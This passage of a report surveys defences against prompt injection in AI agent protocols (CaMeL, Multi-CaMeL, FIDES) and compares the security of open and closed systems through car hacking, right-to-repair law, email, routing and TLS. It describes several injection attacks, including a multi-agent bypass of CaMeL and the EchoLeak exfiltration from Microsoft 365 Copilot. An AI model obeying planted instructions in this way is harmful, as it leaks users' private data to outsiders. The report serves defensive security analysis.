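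### CaMeL: planning before reading

Filters that search for planted instructions do not exclude any server, but in tests, attackers who adapt to the filters can often get past them. CaMeL, which Debenedetti and colleagues introduced in 2025, lets a model read untrusted text but prevents that text from adding actions to the plan.

CaMeL builds on Willison's earlier idea of using two models, only one of which reads untrusted text. Suppose a user asks an assistant to email Priya a summary of Monday's meeting notes.

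1. A planning model reads the request and the tool descriptions, but not the notes. It writes a short program that finds the notes, summarises them and emails the summary to Priya.
2. A conventional program called the interpreter finds the notes and stores them in a variable. The planning model never sees them.
3. The interpreter sends the notes to a quarantined model, which has no tools. This model writes the summary, and the interpreter stores that as well.
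4. The interpreter tags each stored value with its source and the people who may read it. The summary inherits the tags of the notes.
5. Before sending the email, the interpreter checks the tags against a security policy. If Priya may read the notes, it sends the summary. If not, it blocks the email or asks the user.

If an outsider has added a sentence to the notes telling the assistant to send the customer list to a stranger, the quarantined model might follow it and write a strange summary, but it can't open the customer list or send an email. The planning model wrote the program before the quarantined model read the sentence, and the program sends only one email, to Priya.

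The tags matter when the notes supply part of an action. If the user asks the assistant to email whoever missed the meeting, the address has to come from the notes. In a similar example in *The LLMbda Calculus* (2026), an address taken from an untrusted email stays marked as untrusted. A policy can then require the user to confirm the address.

CaMeL can't make the notes true, so Priya may receive a false summary. Untrusted data can also influence which of the planned steps the program takes. If the program sends a reminder only when the notes list a task as unfinished, a false note can trigger the reminder. And if the user says "do whatever this email asks", the planning model can't write a useful plan without reading the email.

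CaMeL's most serious limitation for open systems is that its planning model treats tool descriptions as trusted, so a poisoned description from a stranger's server could influence the plan. CaMeL protects an agent that reads strangers' text through trustworthy tools. If the tools also come from strangers, someone needs to check or rewrite their descriptions.

### CaMeL's results and costs

Early tests of CaMeL and a related system, FIDES, used AgentDojo, a 2024 benchmark with office, banking, messaging and travel tasks. Kolluri and colleagues report that these defences reduced task completion by up to 30%. They argue that the comparison was unfair because it counted a task as failed if the defence blocked an action, while the undefended agent could act without approval. Many applications would have paused both agents for approval.

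Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues tested CaMeL on newer models in *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (2026) and found a way around it when agents delegate work. They asked a coordinating agent to send a summary of job applicants' details on Slack, and planted an instruction in the applicant database. One agent fetched the records, and the coordinating agent included a summary of them in its request to a notification agent. The notification agent treated the whole request as its user's instructions, so its planning model read the planted text and added a step that emailed the applicants' details to an outside address.

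All three agents used CaMeL, and each followed its own plan correctly. The failure occurred when untrusted data passed from one agent to another and became a trusted instruction. Multi-CaMeL addresses this by sending instructions and data separately, and its interpreter blocks any tool output from entering the instructions.

They adapted AgentDojo for groups of agents and ran 949 attacks on each model in each setting. The table shows the attack success rates.

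| Model | No CaMeL | CaMeL in each agent | Multi-CaMeL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 1.5% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| GPT-4.1 | 36.1% | 0.5% | 0.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 24.6% | 0.4% | 0.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | 2.1% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Average | 12.9% | 0.2% | 0.0% |

GPT-5.5 resisted every attack without CaMeL, so these figures show no benefit for that model. Peters-Gill and colleagues warn that the model may still fail against better attacks, since adaptive attackers in a large test succeeded at least sometimes against every leading model. The case for using CaMeL with strong models is that its protection against added actions doesn't depend on the model detecting the attack.

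On another benchmark, of multi-step professional tasks, using CaMeL in each agent reduced task completion by 21.6 percentage points on average, and by 13.4 points for the two strongest models. Multi-CaMeL reduced it by a further 3.2 points on average, but by less than one point for the two strongest models.

CaMeL also depends on other people's software in two ways. The planning model writes its program before any tool returns output, so it needs the output's format in advance, and the researchers had to add that format to every tool description. MCP makes output schemas optional, so many servers may need the same work. Multi-CaMeL requires the receiving agent to keep data away from its planning model. A company can ensure this for its own agents, but an A2A client can't check whether an outside agent does it.

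### Labels for data that passes through MCP

Costa, Köpf and colleagues (2025) at Microsoft designed FIDES, which uses a form of information-flow control to label data and check the labels before each action. FIDES is more flexible than CaMeL because it lets the planning model read untrusted text, but it then restricts what the agent can do next.

One label shows whether data is trusted, and another shows who may read it. Anything produced from several sources gets the most restrictive combination of their labels. Microsoft gives the example of an agent that answers Alex's email. One message, which Alex and Priya may read, contains unpublished sales figures. Another is from Marco, who asks about sales. After the agent has read both, the only permitted reader of its answer is Alex:

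{Alex, Priya} ∩ {Alex, Marco} = {Alex}

The system therefore won't send the answer to Marco without approval. The check that prevents theft also catches honest mistakes like this one, where nobody has attacked the agent. If Priya had copied Marco into the original message, he would be a permitted reader and the agent could reply without approval.

In the GitHub case, the public bug report would make the agent's context untrusted, and the private projects would make it private. A policy would then stop the agent from posting publicly. The agent could still work without interruption on tasks that involved only public or only private projects.

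By late 2026, Microsoft had built parts of this design into products. GitHub's MCP server can attach labels to its results, and the coding agent GitHub Copilot CLI has experimental support for checking them. The labels travel in a metadata field that MCP already provides, so clients that don't support them keep working. But Copilot CLI enforces policies only for selected GitHub tools, and not yet for other MCP servers. Microsoft plans to propose adding labels and policies to the standard.

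For servers without labels, Microsoft offers an experimental gateway that adds them. For each tool, someone has to describe the output, write a function that assigns labels, and choose or write a policy, which adds up to 30 pieces of configuration for a server with ten tools. This brings back some of the work that the standard saved on private connectors. Microsoft suggests reducing this work by inferring cautious labels from MCP's existing annotations.

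The default labels can also be wrong. In May 2026, Microsoft added FIDES as an experimental feature to its software for building agents. Microsoft's *Stop prompt injection from hijacking your agent* (2026) acknowledges that this version treats data from an unlabelled tool as trusted and public. This default is convenient for a developer's own tools but dangerous for tools from strangers. GitHub's server labels files and issues from private projects as trusted. If an employee copies a customer's email into a private project, any instruction planted in the email would also be labelled trusted.

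Estimates of how much defences hinder agents vary widely. *Formal Policy Enforcement for Agentic Systems* (2026) tested GPT-4o on AgentDojo with the benchmark's built-in defence. The agent completed 83.7% of tasks with that defence alone, 62.5% with the researchers' own additional policy, and 33.2% with the FIDES policy. The model was old, and the researchers were comparing FIDES with their own work, but the result shows how much a restrictive policy can block. *Flowsh* (2026), which adds flow control to an agent's command line, reports 25% to 34% more running time and 24% to 55% more tokens.

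Defences can also be expensive to run. *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (2026) reports that 17 computer-use tasks cost $5.40 in model fees with CaMeL and $76.07 with FIDES.

Flow control can also save people time. Kolluri and colleagues compared it with asking the user to approve every consequential action. A basic version reduced approvals by a factor of up to 1.5 without lowering task completion. Telling the agent about the labels and policies, so that it could plan around them, reduced approvals by a factor of up to 1.9 compared with FIDES. A company that already interrupts its employees before every important action may therefore find flow control less burdensome than it would expect from the completion rates.

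### A stranger's server or an approved partner

The table compares the defences by what they stop and how they affect an unknown server.

| Defence | Mainly stops | What can still go wrong | Can an unknown server take part? |
|---|---|---|---|
| User approval | Harmful actions that the user notices | Users approve without reading | Yes, with more interruptions |
| Pinning | Changes after approval | The approved version is malicious | Yes, with a review of each change |
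| Private registry or server allowlist | Unapproved servers | An approved server misbehaves | Only after the company approves it |
| Gateway checking identity and scope | Calls without permission | Planted text misuses valid permissions | Usually only after registration |
| Signed messages | Tampering and reuse | The signed content is false or harmful | Yes, if it supports signing |
| Attested skills | Invented qualifications | A qualified agent behaves badly | If the client trusts an issuer that vouches for it |
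| Separating the three abilities | Theft of private data | Other harmful actions | Yes, but not in every combination |
| CaMeL | Outside text adding actions | False content and poisoned tool descriptions | Yes, if someone checks its descriptions and supplies output formats |
| Flow control with labels | Forbidden uses of labelled data | Wrong or missing labels | Yes, with cautious labels |

Private registries and server allowlists are the clearest cases of approved-partner lists. Gateways often become such lists too, because someone has to register each server. These defences suit a bank that needs 15 known services, but they give up much of what an open standard offers, since a new service can't reach the bank's agents just by following the standard.

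Flow control is a compromise that lets a host admit an unknown server with restrictions. The host could send the server only public data, treat every result as untrusted, and require approval before those results influence an important action. It would also have to keep the server's tool descriptions away from the planning model, perhaps by writing a short description itself. An unknown weather service would remain almost as useful under these restrictions, because it needs only a place and a date.

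Labels can stop an agent from sending a private document to an unknown operator, but this also prevents the agent from using a stranger's contract-translation service, which has to read the contract. If the customer allows the transfer, labels can't control what the operator does with the contract. The customer therefore has to trust the operator, run a confined copy of the translation software on its own computers, or do without the service.

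## Whether closed systems are safer

A company can avoid using strangers' servers by buying its agents, tools and connections from one supplier. If openness causes most of the risk, such closed systems should have a clearly better security record. Cars are a good test because a carmaker chooses every computer in the vehicle and usually keeps the details secret.

### A network that trusts all its parts

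A luxury car of around 2010 contained up to 70 small computers, which controlled systems from the engine to the radio. They exchanged most of their messages over the Controller Area Network (CAN), which Foster and Koscher (2015) describe as a broadcast network. A CAN message has a label for its content but no signature and no field that identifies the sender. The brake controller therefore can't distinguish a command sent by the proper computer from one sent by a radio that an attacker has taken over.

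This was sensible while the carmaker's own parts were the only devices on the network. *Experimental Security Analysis of a Modern Automobile* (Koscher et al., 2010) tested what another device could do once attached. The device could override the engine and apply or release individual brakes, whatever the driver did. Critics replied that an attacker who could get into the car to attach a device could just as easily cut the brake lines.

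A year later, the same research group took up this objection in *Comprehensive Experimental Analyses of Automotive Attack Surfaces*. Checkoway, McCoy and colleagues looked for ways to attack a mass-produced sedan without direct physical access. They found exploitable flaws in mechanics' diagnostic equipment, the media player, the Bluetooth hands-free system and the built-in cellular connection, and each flaw could give an attacker control of the car. A remote attacker could also track the car and listen to conversations inside it.

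US law requires one of the entry points, the OBD-II diagnostic port, which mechanics use to find faults and update software. It typically connects directly to the car's main networks. The laptops mechanics plug into it are usually online, as some manufacturers require, so an attacker who compromised a dealership's computers could reach every car serviced there. Carmakers, not lawmakers, decided how much a device connected to the port could control.

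Carmakers added the other entry points by choice, as features of their own products. Secrecy did little to protect these features, because an attacker can buy the same model and study it. Checkoway and colleagues blamed part of the problem on how the industry is organised. Many flaws arose where code from different suppliers interacted, and carmakers often couldn't inspect that code, even though it ran in their own closed systems.

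### The Jeep recall

In July 2015, the security researchers Charlie Miller and Chris Valasek took control of a Jeep Cherokee from miles away while a reporter was driving it on a motorway. They got in through the built-in entertainment system's cellular connection and stopped the accelerator from working. Fiat Chrysler, which made the car, recalled 1.4 million vehicles.

The weakness came from a design choice within a closed product. The manufacturer had selected the entertainment system and linked it to the rest of the car, and no independent repairer, outside app or accessory was involved. Having few companies involved helped with the response. The mobile operator blocked the route on its own network, which protected cars whose owners did nothing. But one manufacturer had also put the same weakness into all 1.4 million vehicles.

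### The Massachusetts law

Most new cars have telematics, a wireless link that sends data about the car to its manufacturer. In November 2020, Massachusetts voters voted to give owners and independent repair shops access to the repair data too. WBUR's *Mass. judge dismisses final 'right to repair' law challenges* (2025) puts the margin at roughly three to one.

The Massachusetts law, *An Act to Enhance, Update and Protect the 2013 Motor Vehicle Right*, applies to cars with telematics from model year 2022 onward. Manufacturers must equip these cars with an "inter-operable, standardized and open access platform". Owners use the platform through a mobile app and can give a repair shop access until the repair is finished or for another agreed period. Access includes sending commands to the car's components when a repair requires it. A shop or owner wrongly denied access can claim triple damages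 or $10,000, whichever is greater.

Another clause bars manufacturers from requiring their own authorisation for access to a car's onboard diagnostic systems, unless the authorisation system is the same for all makes and an independent body runs it. The law therefore allows checks on a mechanic's credentials, provided that no manufacturer controls the checks. Such a system is plausible, since carmakers have already helped design a shared authority for V2X certificates, but no equivalent for repairs existed when the law passed.

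The Alliance for Automotive Innovation, the manufacturers' trade group, sued in December 2020, arguing mainly that federal safety law overrides the state's. On 30 May 2023, the judge then handling the case declined to block enforcement. He noted that no federal agency had supported the manufacturers' position, according to the law firm Duane Morris (2023).

Two weeks later, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA, 2023) wrote to 22 carmakers that the state law conflicted with federal law and that they should obey federal law. It warned that an attacker could use open remote access to control the steering, acceleration or brakes of many cars at once. It also objected to manufacturers switching off telematics to avoid complying with the state law, because telematics can summon help after a crash and deliver safety fixes.

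By 22 August, NHTSA (2023) had accepted a compromise in which federal law would not prevent a manufacturer from giving repairers wireless access at close range only, for example over Bluetooth. The Massachusetts Attorney General's Office (2023) confirmed the same day that this was one way to comply.

Short-range wireless connections make it much harder to attack thousands of cars on the road at once, because an attacker has to get near each one. They do not make an individual car secure. Checkoway and colleagues broke into a car through Bluetooth, and they noted that special antennas can extend Bluetooth's normal range of about ten metres.

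Repairers disliked the compromise. The Auto Care Association (2023), which represents independent repair businesses, said that Bluetooth would not create the level playing field voters expected. In a letter published by Jake Auchincloss's office (*Auchincloss Leads Letter to Protect Vehicle Owners and Small Businesses*, 2023), three members of Congress complained of a double standard. They objected that manufacturers would keep their own long-range access while NHTSA treated the same access for independent shops as a danger.

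In February 2025, a second judge, Denise Casper, dismissed the rest of the lawsuit. MLex's *US automakers fail to get Massachusetts right-to-repair law blocked* (2025) reports that she found the trade group had no standing to sue and had not proved that the law obstructed the aims of Congress. Law360's *Alliance for Automotive Innovation v. Andrea Joy Campbell* adds that the ruling relied on a narrow reading of the law's scope. The ruling concerns how state and federal law fit together, so it is weak evidence that open remote access is safe.

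The manufacturers appealed. *First Circuit Appears Skeptical About Aspects of Mass. Data Law* (Bigelow, 2026) describes the hearing on 3 February 2026. The trade group argued that the law in effect forbids access controls, because it allows them only through a standardised system that doesn't exist. The state replied that manufacturers could comply by disabling telematics, as two had done. One judge said this result "troubled" her, and the panel suggested mediation.

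The state refused, partly because its Attorney General can't amend the statute. *Automotive Right to Repair Proceeds Cautiously While Awaiting First Circuit Decision* (Bigelow and Wilson, 2026) reports that the court had not ruled by 24 August. Maine, whose voters approved a similar law in 2023, has created a commission to oversee compliance and given manufacturers until September 2027 to provide the platform. In Congress, a House committee removed the wireless access provisions from a national repair bill in May 2026.

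### Security or control

Both sides of the Massachusetts repair dispute use the Jeep case. NHTSA cited the recall to show that a remote path to a car's controls can be a safety defect. Secure Repairs (2025), a coalition of security professionals allied with the repairers, cites the same hack to show that keeping outsiders away from repair data did not protect anyone. Both readings are fair, since the Jeep had a dangerous remote path that was built by a manufacturer with a closed system.

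Secure Repairs' *Statement on Ruling Upholding Massachusetts Auto Right to Repair Law* gives a newer example, a flaw in Subaru's connected service that a security researcher reported in January 2025. The flaw exposed drivers' data and the locations of millions of cars, and an attacker needed little more than a licence plate number to exploit it. Subaru fixed the flaw. This system was also closed to independent repairers.

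These examples show that closed systems can fail badly, but not that opening them would be harmless. If a manufacturer struggles to protect one remote service, giving thousands of repair shops access to it could make it less secure. At trial, Craig Smith, a car security expert who testified for the state, said that manufacturers could let shops send commands without giving up security. By Secure Repairs' account, the industry's expert agreed that manufacturers could build such a system with enough time and money. If so, the dispute is less about whether secure access is possible than about who pays for it, who controls it and how soon it must be ready. The original deadline was unrealistic, since voters passed the law in late 2020 and it applied to model year 2022 cars.

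Repairers suspect that manufacturers use security as a pretext. *Closing Shop* (Wiens, Proctor and O'Reilly, 2026) describes cars that send fault warnings to the manufacturer and then advise the driver to visit a dealer. The independent shop doesn't get the warning, so the dealer has the first chance to offer a repair. In the paper's survey of independent shops, 88% of mechanics had turned away work in the past year because they lacked a manufacturer's software. The paper estimates that buying, downloading and logging in to such software takes 83 million hours a year, worth about $12 billion.

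The dollar figure uses the rates that shops charge customers, about $145 an hour, so it is well above what mechanics earn for that time. All three authors also work for organisations that campaign for repair rights. Even so, manufacturers clearly have a commercial reason to restrict access. This makes their security claims less trustworthy, but they can still be correct.

The two motives are hard to separate in the case of secure gateways, devices in the car that block commands from the diagnostic port unless the mechanic's tool is authorised. A gateway addresses the weakness that Koscher and colleagues demonstrated, but it also lets the manufacturer decide who may repair the car and at what price. Wiens and colleagues want lawmakers to stop manufacturers from requiring gateways for regular repairs. That would remove a real protection along with the fee. The neutral authority in the Massachusetts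 law is a better answer, because mechanics would still need authorisation but would not have to get it from a competitor.

A manufacturer concerned only with security should find that arrangement acceptable once somebody has built it. NHTSA has said it doesn't consider any type of repairer a greater threat than another. The arrangement could also let shops receive fault codes remotely but send commands only at close range, which would remove much of the dealers' commercial advantage without giving more parties remote control of the brakes. Remote fault codes would still need protection, since data about a car can reveal a lot about its driver.

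### A flaw in one supplier's assistant

The cars in these cases ran conventional software. EchoLeak, which the security company Aim Security disclosed in June 2025, was a flaw in a closed product that contains a language model, Microsoft 365 Copilot. Copilot can search a company's emails, documents and chats to answer employees' questions. Microsoft supplied both the assistant and its connections to that data, so the attack did not need a third-party MCP server.

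An outsider only had to email planted instructions to an employee, who did not have to click on anything. If Copilot later retrieved the email while answering a question, the instructions could make it put confidential data into a link that sent the data out automatically. Aim's researchers got past both Microsoft's filter for planted instructions and its limits on outside links.

Microsoft rated the flaw critical, repaired it on its own servers and said no customers had been affected. Every customer got the repair without installing anything, whereas installed copies of the fake Postmark package kept working after its removal. But customers also depended on Microsoft for the repair, which took about five months by Aim's account, because they could not have examined or corrected the assistant's code themselves.

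The product did not allow other companies' tools, but it accepted email from anyone. An assistant with built-in connections instead of MCP can still mistake data for instructions, although prompt injection succeeded somewhat less often without MCP in the two experimental comparisons. A fully closed assistant would have to ignore text from outside the company, and few companies would pay for an assistant that couldn't read customers' emails.

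### Opening encrypted messengers

The largest messaging apps were closed systems, but the European Union's Digital Markets Act requires them to exchange messages with competitors that ask. The apps must keep the same level of security, including end-to-end encryption, which prevents anyone but the sender and recipient from reading a message.

Blessing and Anderson (2023), in *One Protocol to Rule Them All?*, examined what it would take for encrypted messaging apps to work with each other. Agreeing on an encryption method is only part of the work. Suppose Ana uses one app and Ben another. Ana's app needs Ben's public key and has to get it from Ben's provider. If that provider is dishonest or careless, it can supply an impostor's key, and Ana's app will then encrypt her messages for the impostor. In a closed app, Ana has to trust only one provider's list of keys.

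Spam is also harder to control across services. A provider can't read encrypted messages, so it relies on users' reports and on signs such as a new account contacting hundreds of people. When the sender uses another service, the recipient's provider sees fewer of these signs and can't close the account. The two providers could share more data about their users, but that would reduce privacy. The apps also need to tell users clearly which protections still apply when a contact uses another service.

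These are good reasons for caution, but when a closed app can't exchange messages with other apps, its users often fall back on a less secure channel. For years, messages from Apple's iMessage to Android phones went out as ordinary text messages, which mobile operators can read. In December 2023, the start-up Beeper released an app that let Android users send encrypted messages to iMessage without Apple's permission. Apple blocked it within days, citing risks to security and privacy. Apple had reason to object to software that impersonated its devices, but blocking the app also returned those conversations to unencrypted text messages.

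Messaging services have so far opened up cautiously under the EU rules. Meta published its terms for connecting to WhatsApp and Messenger in March 2024. Partners have to sign an agreement and either use the Signal encryption protocol, which WhatsApp uses, or show that theirs is equally secure. In November 2025, WhatsApp announced its first two partners in Europe, the little-known services BirdyChat and Haiket. Users have to turn on messaging with other apps. Signal and Threema, two messaging apps known for strong privacy, had already declined to take part because they feared it would weaken their protections.

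This arrangement avoids most of the dangers that Blessing and Anderson described, because WhatsApp deals with a few known companies instead of anyone who follows a public standard. It also gives users little of the benefit. It has too few partners so far to show whether encrypted messaging between many independent services would be safe.

### How many parties and how much each can reach

The best security argument for closure is that every additional party with access is another one that an attacker can compromise. Suppose each of 1,000 repair shops has a 0.1% chance per year of losing its login to a thief. The chance that at least one does is:

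1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰ = 63%

If the manufacturer's own system has the same 0.1% chance of a break-in, a closed arrangement looks far safer. But the harm also depends on how many cars each login can reach. If a shop's login works only for the 20 cars it is repairing, thefts expose an average of 20 cars a year:

1,000 × 0.001 × 20 = 20

A manufacturer's system that can reach 1.4 million cars exposes an average of 1,400:

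0.001 × 1,400,000 = 1,400

The manufacturer keeps its own access, so opening access to shops would raise the total, but only from 1,400 to 1,420. If a flaw in the shared platform let any shop's login reach every car, however, there would be a 63% chance each year of exposing all 1.4 million. NHTSA's objection makes the most sense as a worry about that case. The probabilities are invented, and a large manufacturer can probably protect its system better than a small garage can, but the example shows why limiting what each login can reach matters more than the number of shops.

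With agents, too, a trusted supplier's assistant that can search every mailbox can do much more harm than a stranger's weather server under tight restrictions. Central review reduces a different part of the risk. It could have exposed the Postmark impostor, but Fiat Chrysler and Microsoft were genuine suppliers with every opportunity to review their own products.

Nobody seems to have measured whether closed agent systems suffer fewer successful attacks than comparable open ones. Counting published flaws would be misleading, because a vendor can fix a flaw in its own service without announcing it, and customers may hear of it only if outside researchers found it first.

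Closed systems also lead people to improvise connections. Some insurers gave drivers a small device that plugged into the car's diagnostic port and reported how they drove. In August 2015, Foster, Koscher and two colleagues showed that they could take over one such device remotely and use it to operate a Corvette's brakes. The device gave the car a remote connection that the carmaker did not control, and the carmaker had not approved the device or limited what it could do.

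If a company's approved assistant can't connect to its invoicing service, an employee may let a browser-controlling agent log in with the employee's own password. That agent can then do everything the employee can, including approving payments, even if the task only requires permission to read one invoice.

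## Adding security after a protocol has spread

Closing a system does not reliably make it safer, so a lot depends on whether people can repair an open standard already in use. Engineers have tried to do this for email, internet routing, caller identification and web encryption, but only the work on web encryption is close to finished.

### Usefulness before security

In *What Makes for a Successful Protocol?*, Thaler and Aboba (2008) presented eight case studies for the Internet Architecture Board, a committee that oversees the internet's technical direction. They concluded that a protocol's initial success depends most on whether it meets a real need and whether early adopters benefit even if most other people haven't adopted it yet. Security and good technical design had little effect.

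The web is a clear example of a protocol that spread before it was secure. It beat the older Gopher system partly because web pages could contain forms, which made online shopping possible. But the early web had no way to protect a credit card number in transit, and its basic login method sent passwords unencrypted. Security became an issue only after the web had succeeded. WEP, the first encryption method for Wi-Fi, used its cipher incorrectly but still spread widely, because it had no competitor and the owner of each network could turn it on without asking anyone else.

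Thaler and Aboba suggest that security comes later because attackers take little interest in a protocol until enough people use it. A team that delays its launch to improve security therefore loses time immediately but benefits only years later. Once a protocol is popular enough to attract attackers, it can survive if its designers left room for changes, as the designers of Wi-Fi did when they allowed for replacements for WEP. Some early multiplayer games failed because their developers couldn't stop players from cheating.

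Eight hand-picked cases can't show how many protocols failed because they were insecure. One of the eight, SSH, also shows that security can help a protocol spread if it takes little effort to set up. SSH, which lets people log in to remote computers over an encrypted connection, beat rivals that offered similar protection but needed more preparation. Its users accepted an unknown computer's key the first time they connected. Users liked this shortcut, although experts criticised it and the first version of SSH had a flaw that let an attacker sit between the two computers.

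MCP's early history fits the pattern. The code was free, and a single developer could benefit from connecting one application to one server. The NSA has also compared MCP to early web protocols.

### The cost of rejecting unsigned messages

Adding signatures to a protocol that is already popular is hard because they help most when nearly everyone uses them. Suppose a mail service receives 1,000 honest messages and 50 forged ones a day. 60% of the honest messages are signed, and forgers can't produce valid signatures. If the service rejects all unsigned mail, it stops all 50 forgeries but loses 400 honest messages. It therefore accepts unsigned mail, and a forger can get through by leaving the signature off.

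The service would do better to reject unsigned mail only if enough senders signed. Say that one delivered forgery does as much harm as two lost honest messages. Rejecting unsigned mail then prevents harm worth 100 lost messages, and if *s* is the share of honest senders who sign, it pays off when

1,000 × (1 − *s*) < 100

or when *s* is above 90%. But at 60%, a sender who doesn't sign loses nothing, because receivers accept the message anyway. Adoption can stall well below the level at which signing would start to protect people.

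One solution is for a sender to announce that it signs all its messages. A receiver can then reject unsigned messages in that sender's name and still accept unsigned messages from everyone else. Otherwise, someone else has to give senders a reason to sign, such as a regulator or a receiver so large that senders need to reach it.

### Email

The original rules of email let any server send a message under any address. SPF, which the IETF published in 2006, lets the owner of a domain, such as a bank, list the servers that may send its mail. DKIM, which followed in 2007, adds a signature to the message. A message could pass either check and still show the reader a false sender, because neither check had to match the visible address. DMARC, which a group of large email companies released in 2012, requires a match. It also lets the domain's owner publish a policy that asks receivers to do nothing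 about mail that fails, treat it as suspicious, or reject it. A reject policy makes strict enforcement practical because receivers know the owner wants failing mail refused.

The largest mailbox providers did the most to spread DMARC. Google and Yahoo began requiring a DMARC record from bulk senders in February 2024. According to DMARCguard's *Google, Yahoo, and Microsoft DMARC Requirements* (2026), Microsoft followed in May 2025, and Gmail began rejecting non-compliant mail that November. In a survey of 1.8 million of the most visited domains, cited by the industry site DMARC Report, the number with valid records rose from 523,921 in 2023 to 937,931 in early 2026.

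However, all three providers accept a policy that asks for no action on failing mail. Berezin found that 458,467 domains in one snapshot published a record, but only 46.9% of those asked receivers to quarantine or reject all failing mail. That share had fallen by 0.44 percentage points in a month. DMARCguard's broader scan of 5.49 million domains found that only 30.4% published a record and 6.0% asked for rejection. Its sample probably includes more neglected domains, and its 6.0% figure counts only the strictest policy.

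Domain owners have some reason to hesitate, because a company often forgets that an outside firm sends its invoices or newsletters, and forwarding can make a legitimate message fail the checks. The usual advice is therefore to start with a policy that takes no action against failing messages, watch the reports and tighten the policy later. As DMARCguard points out, nothing forces the owner to tighten it.

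The providers' rules still had a large effect on their own users. According to DMARC Report, Google says they reduced the number of unauthenticated messages reaching Gmail inboxes by 65%. This figure does not measure fraud, and a fraudster can still register a domain that looks like a bank's and authenticate every message sent from it.

### Internet routing

The networks that make up the internet use the Border Gateway Protocol (BGP) to tell each other which addresses they can reach. BGP's original design gave them no way to check these announcements. In February 2008, Pakistan Telecom tried to block YouTube within Pakistan by announcing a route to some of its addresses. The announcement spread abroad, and for about two hours much of the world couldn't reach YouTube.

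The remedy is the Resource Public Key Infrastructure (RPKI), which the IETF standardised in 2012. The holder of a block of addresses signs a statement that names the network allowed to announce it. Routers can check announcements against these statements, and operators reject those that contradict a statement but accept those that match one or have none. A network that hasn't signed anything therefore stays reachable, and one that has signed gets some protection straight away, so RPKI avoids most of the adoption problem.

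Progress was slow until large carriers began to reject contradictory announcements, with AT&T among the first in 2019. The share of routes with a matching signed statement passed one half in May 2024 for IPv4, the older and still dominant addressing system. Regulators were late to act, and the US Federal Communications Commission (FCC) proposed only in June 2024 that large broadband providers report on their plans for securing BGP.

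The signed statement covers only the network where a route begins. A dishonest network can still claim a short path to the rightful network and attract traffic meant for it, so some false routes would go undetected even if every route had a signed statement.

### Caller identification

Fraudsters can make a phone display almost any number as the caller's. Under the STIR/SHAKEN standards, the phone company where a call starts signs a statement about the number. The strongest of three levels means the company knows the customer and has confirmed their right to use that number. The weakest identifies only where the call entered the company's network.

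Most of the pressure to adopt STIR/SHAKEN came from the law. The US Congress passed the TRACED Act in December 2019, and the FCC required large phone companies to use STIR/SHAKEN in the internet-based parts of their networks by 30 June 2021. Smaller companies got more time. The rule exempted older networks because their equipment can't carry the signature. A call that crosses one of these networks arrives unsigned, even if both the caller's and the recipient's companies have modern equipment.

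This gap grows with the number of companies that handle a call. If a call passes through three networks, and each has an independent 80% chance of preserving the signature, the chance that it arrives is

0.8³ = 51%

In 2024, fewer than half of American calls reached their destination with a signature. A recipient's phone company can't yet reject unsigned calls without also cutting off people whose calls crossed old equipment. The FCC proposed rules for these older networks in April 2025. Thaler and Aboba describe the same dependence on equipment along the path in multicast, a method of sending one stream to many recipients. Multicast hardly spread between networks because every router on the path had to support it.

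### Web encryption

TLS, which encrypts connections to websites, had signatures from the start. Its security problems came from old options that nobody removed. In the 1990s, US export rules limited the strength of encryption in software sold abroad, so programs supported deliberately weak keys. The rules later changed, but many servers kept accepting the weak keys in case an old client needed them.

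A browser and a server begin a TLS connection by agreeing on which cryptographic methods to use. In 2015, researchers published two downgrade attacks, FREAK and Logjam, in which someone who controlled the network between the browser and server could interfere with this negotiation and leave them with a key weak enough to break. Both sides supported strong encryption and were vulnerable only because the weak option was still available.

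Version 1.3 of TLS, published in August 2018, dropped the key-exchange methods that these attacks relied on, along with several outdated ciphers. The server also signs a record of the whole negotiation, so the browser can detect interference. But a server that supports version 1.3 usually supports older versions too, and someone has to switch those off separately. The makers of the main browsers disabled versions 1.0 and 1.1 in 2020, so the owners of old servers had to upgrade or lose visitors.

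By 2024, about 70% of popular websites supported TLS 1.3. Research cited in *Remote MCP Endpoints After the Stateless Revision* (Wang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) found that a few large operators accounted for much of the early growth. TLS had an advantage over caller identification because only the two ends of a connection need to upgrade. Even so, some devices in between broke connections with an unfamiliar version number, so the designers made TLS 1.3 connections look like version 1.2 and put the real version number elsewhere in the message.

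### Accepting imperfect input

The servers that kept weak keys for old clients followed a common rule of internet engineering, usually worded as "be conservative in what you send, and liberal in what you accept". An early form appears in the 1980 specification of the Internet Protocol, next to a warning that readers might interpret the specification differently. When there were only a few experimental programs and the specification was imperfect, tolerating differences between programs kept non-malicious computers connected.

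Thomson and Schinazi (2023), in *Maintaining Robust Protocols*, argue that this tolerance does harm if it continues. They agree that a program should survive bugs and attacks, but they object to quietly accepting messages that break the rules, because other developers then come to depend on the mistake. Some TLS servers, for instance, dropped any connection whose opening message ended with an empty extension field. These servers were so common that developers of correct clients had to arrange their messages to avoid the bug.

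In their account, a protocol tends to settle into one of two states. If most existing programs enforce the rules, a new program that breaks them fails at once and its developer fixes it. If most tolerate the fault, new programs have to tolerate it too. Developers of early programs therefore have the greatest duty to be strict, though they also have the fewest users and the most to gain from connecting to anybody.

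Protocol rules can be too strict. BGP's rules once required a router to reset its connection to a neighbour after a single malformed update. Many operators ignored this rule and dropped only the affected route, and in 2015 the IETF adopted precise rules based on this practice. Thomson and Schinazi accept that excluding old programs can split a protocol's users into groups that can't communicate. Their advice also assumes that people can update their software, which was not true of much telephone equipment. The Internet Architecture Board approved their document with broad but not unanimous support.

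I find their argument strongest for faults that break a written rule.

Email and telephone standards allow unsigned messages and calls, so even a receiver that enforces the standards strictly has no rule for rejecting them until someone changes the standards.

### MCP's five specifications

MCP's maintainers have changed the standard often. Anthropic counts the July 2026 version as the fifth release, and each release after the first tightened the login rules.

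| Specification | Main change to login and trust |
|---|---|
| November 2024 | No authorisation framework |
| March 2025 | A framework based on OAuth 2.1 |
| June 2025 | Clients must state which server a token is for |
| November 2025 | A new way for clients to identify themselves, and permissions requested in stages |
| July 2026 | Clients must check which login service answered, and old features enter a formal phase-out |

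The first version barely covered login because its designers had local use in mind. In *MCP 2026-07-28*, Jaiswal (2026) describes the original setting as one application communicating with a program on the same computer, and says authorisation was often an afterthought in early deployments. Companies then put servers on the internet, where anyone could try to connect.

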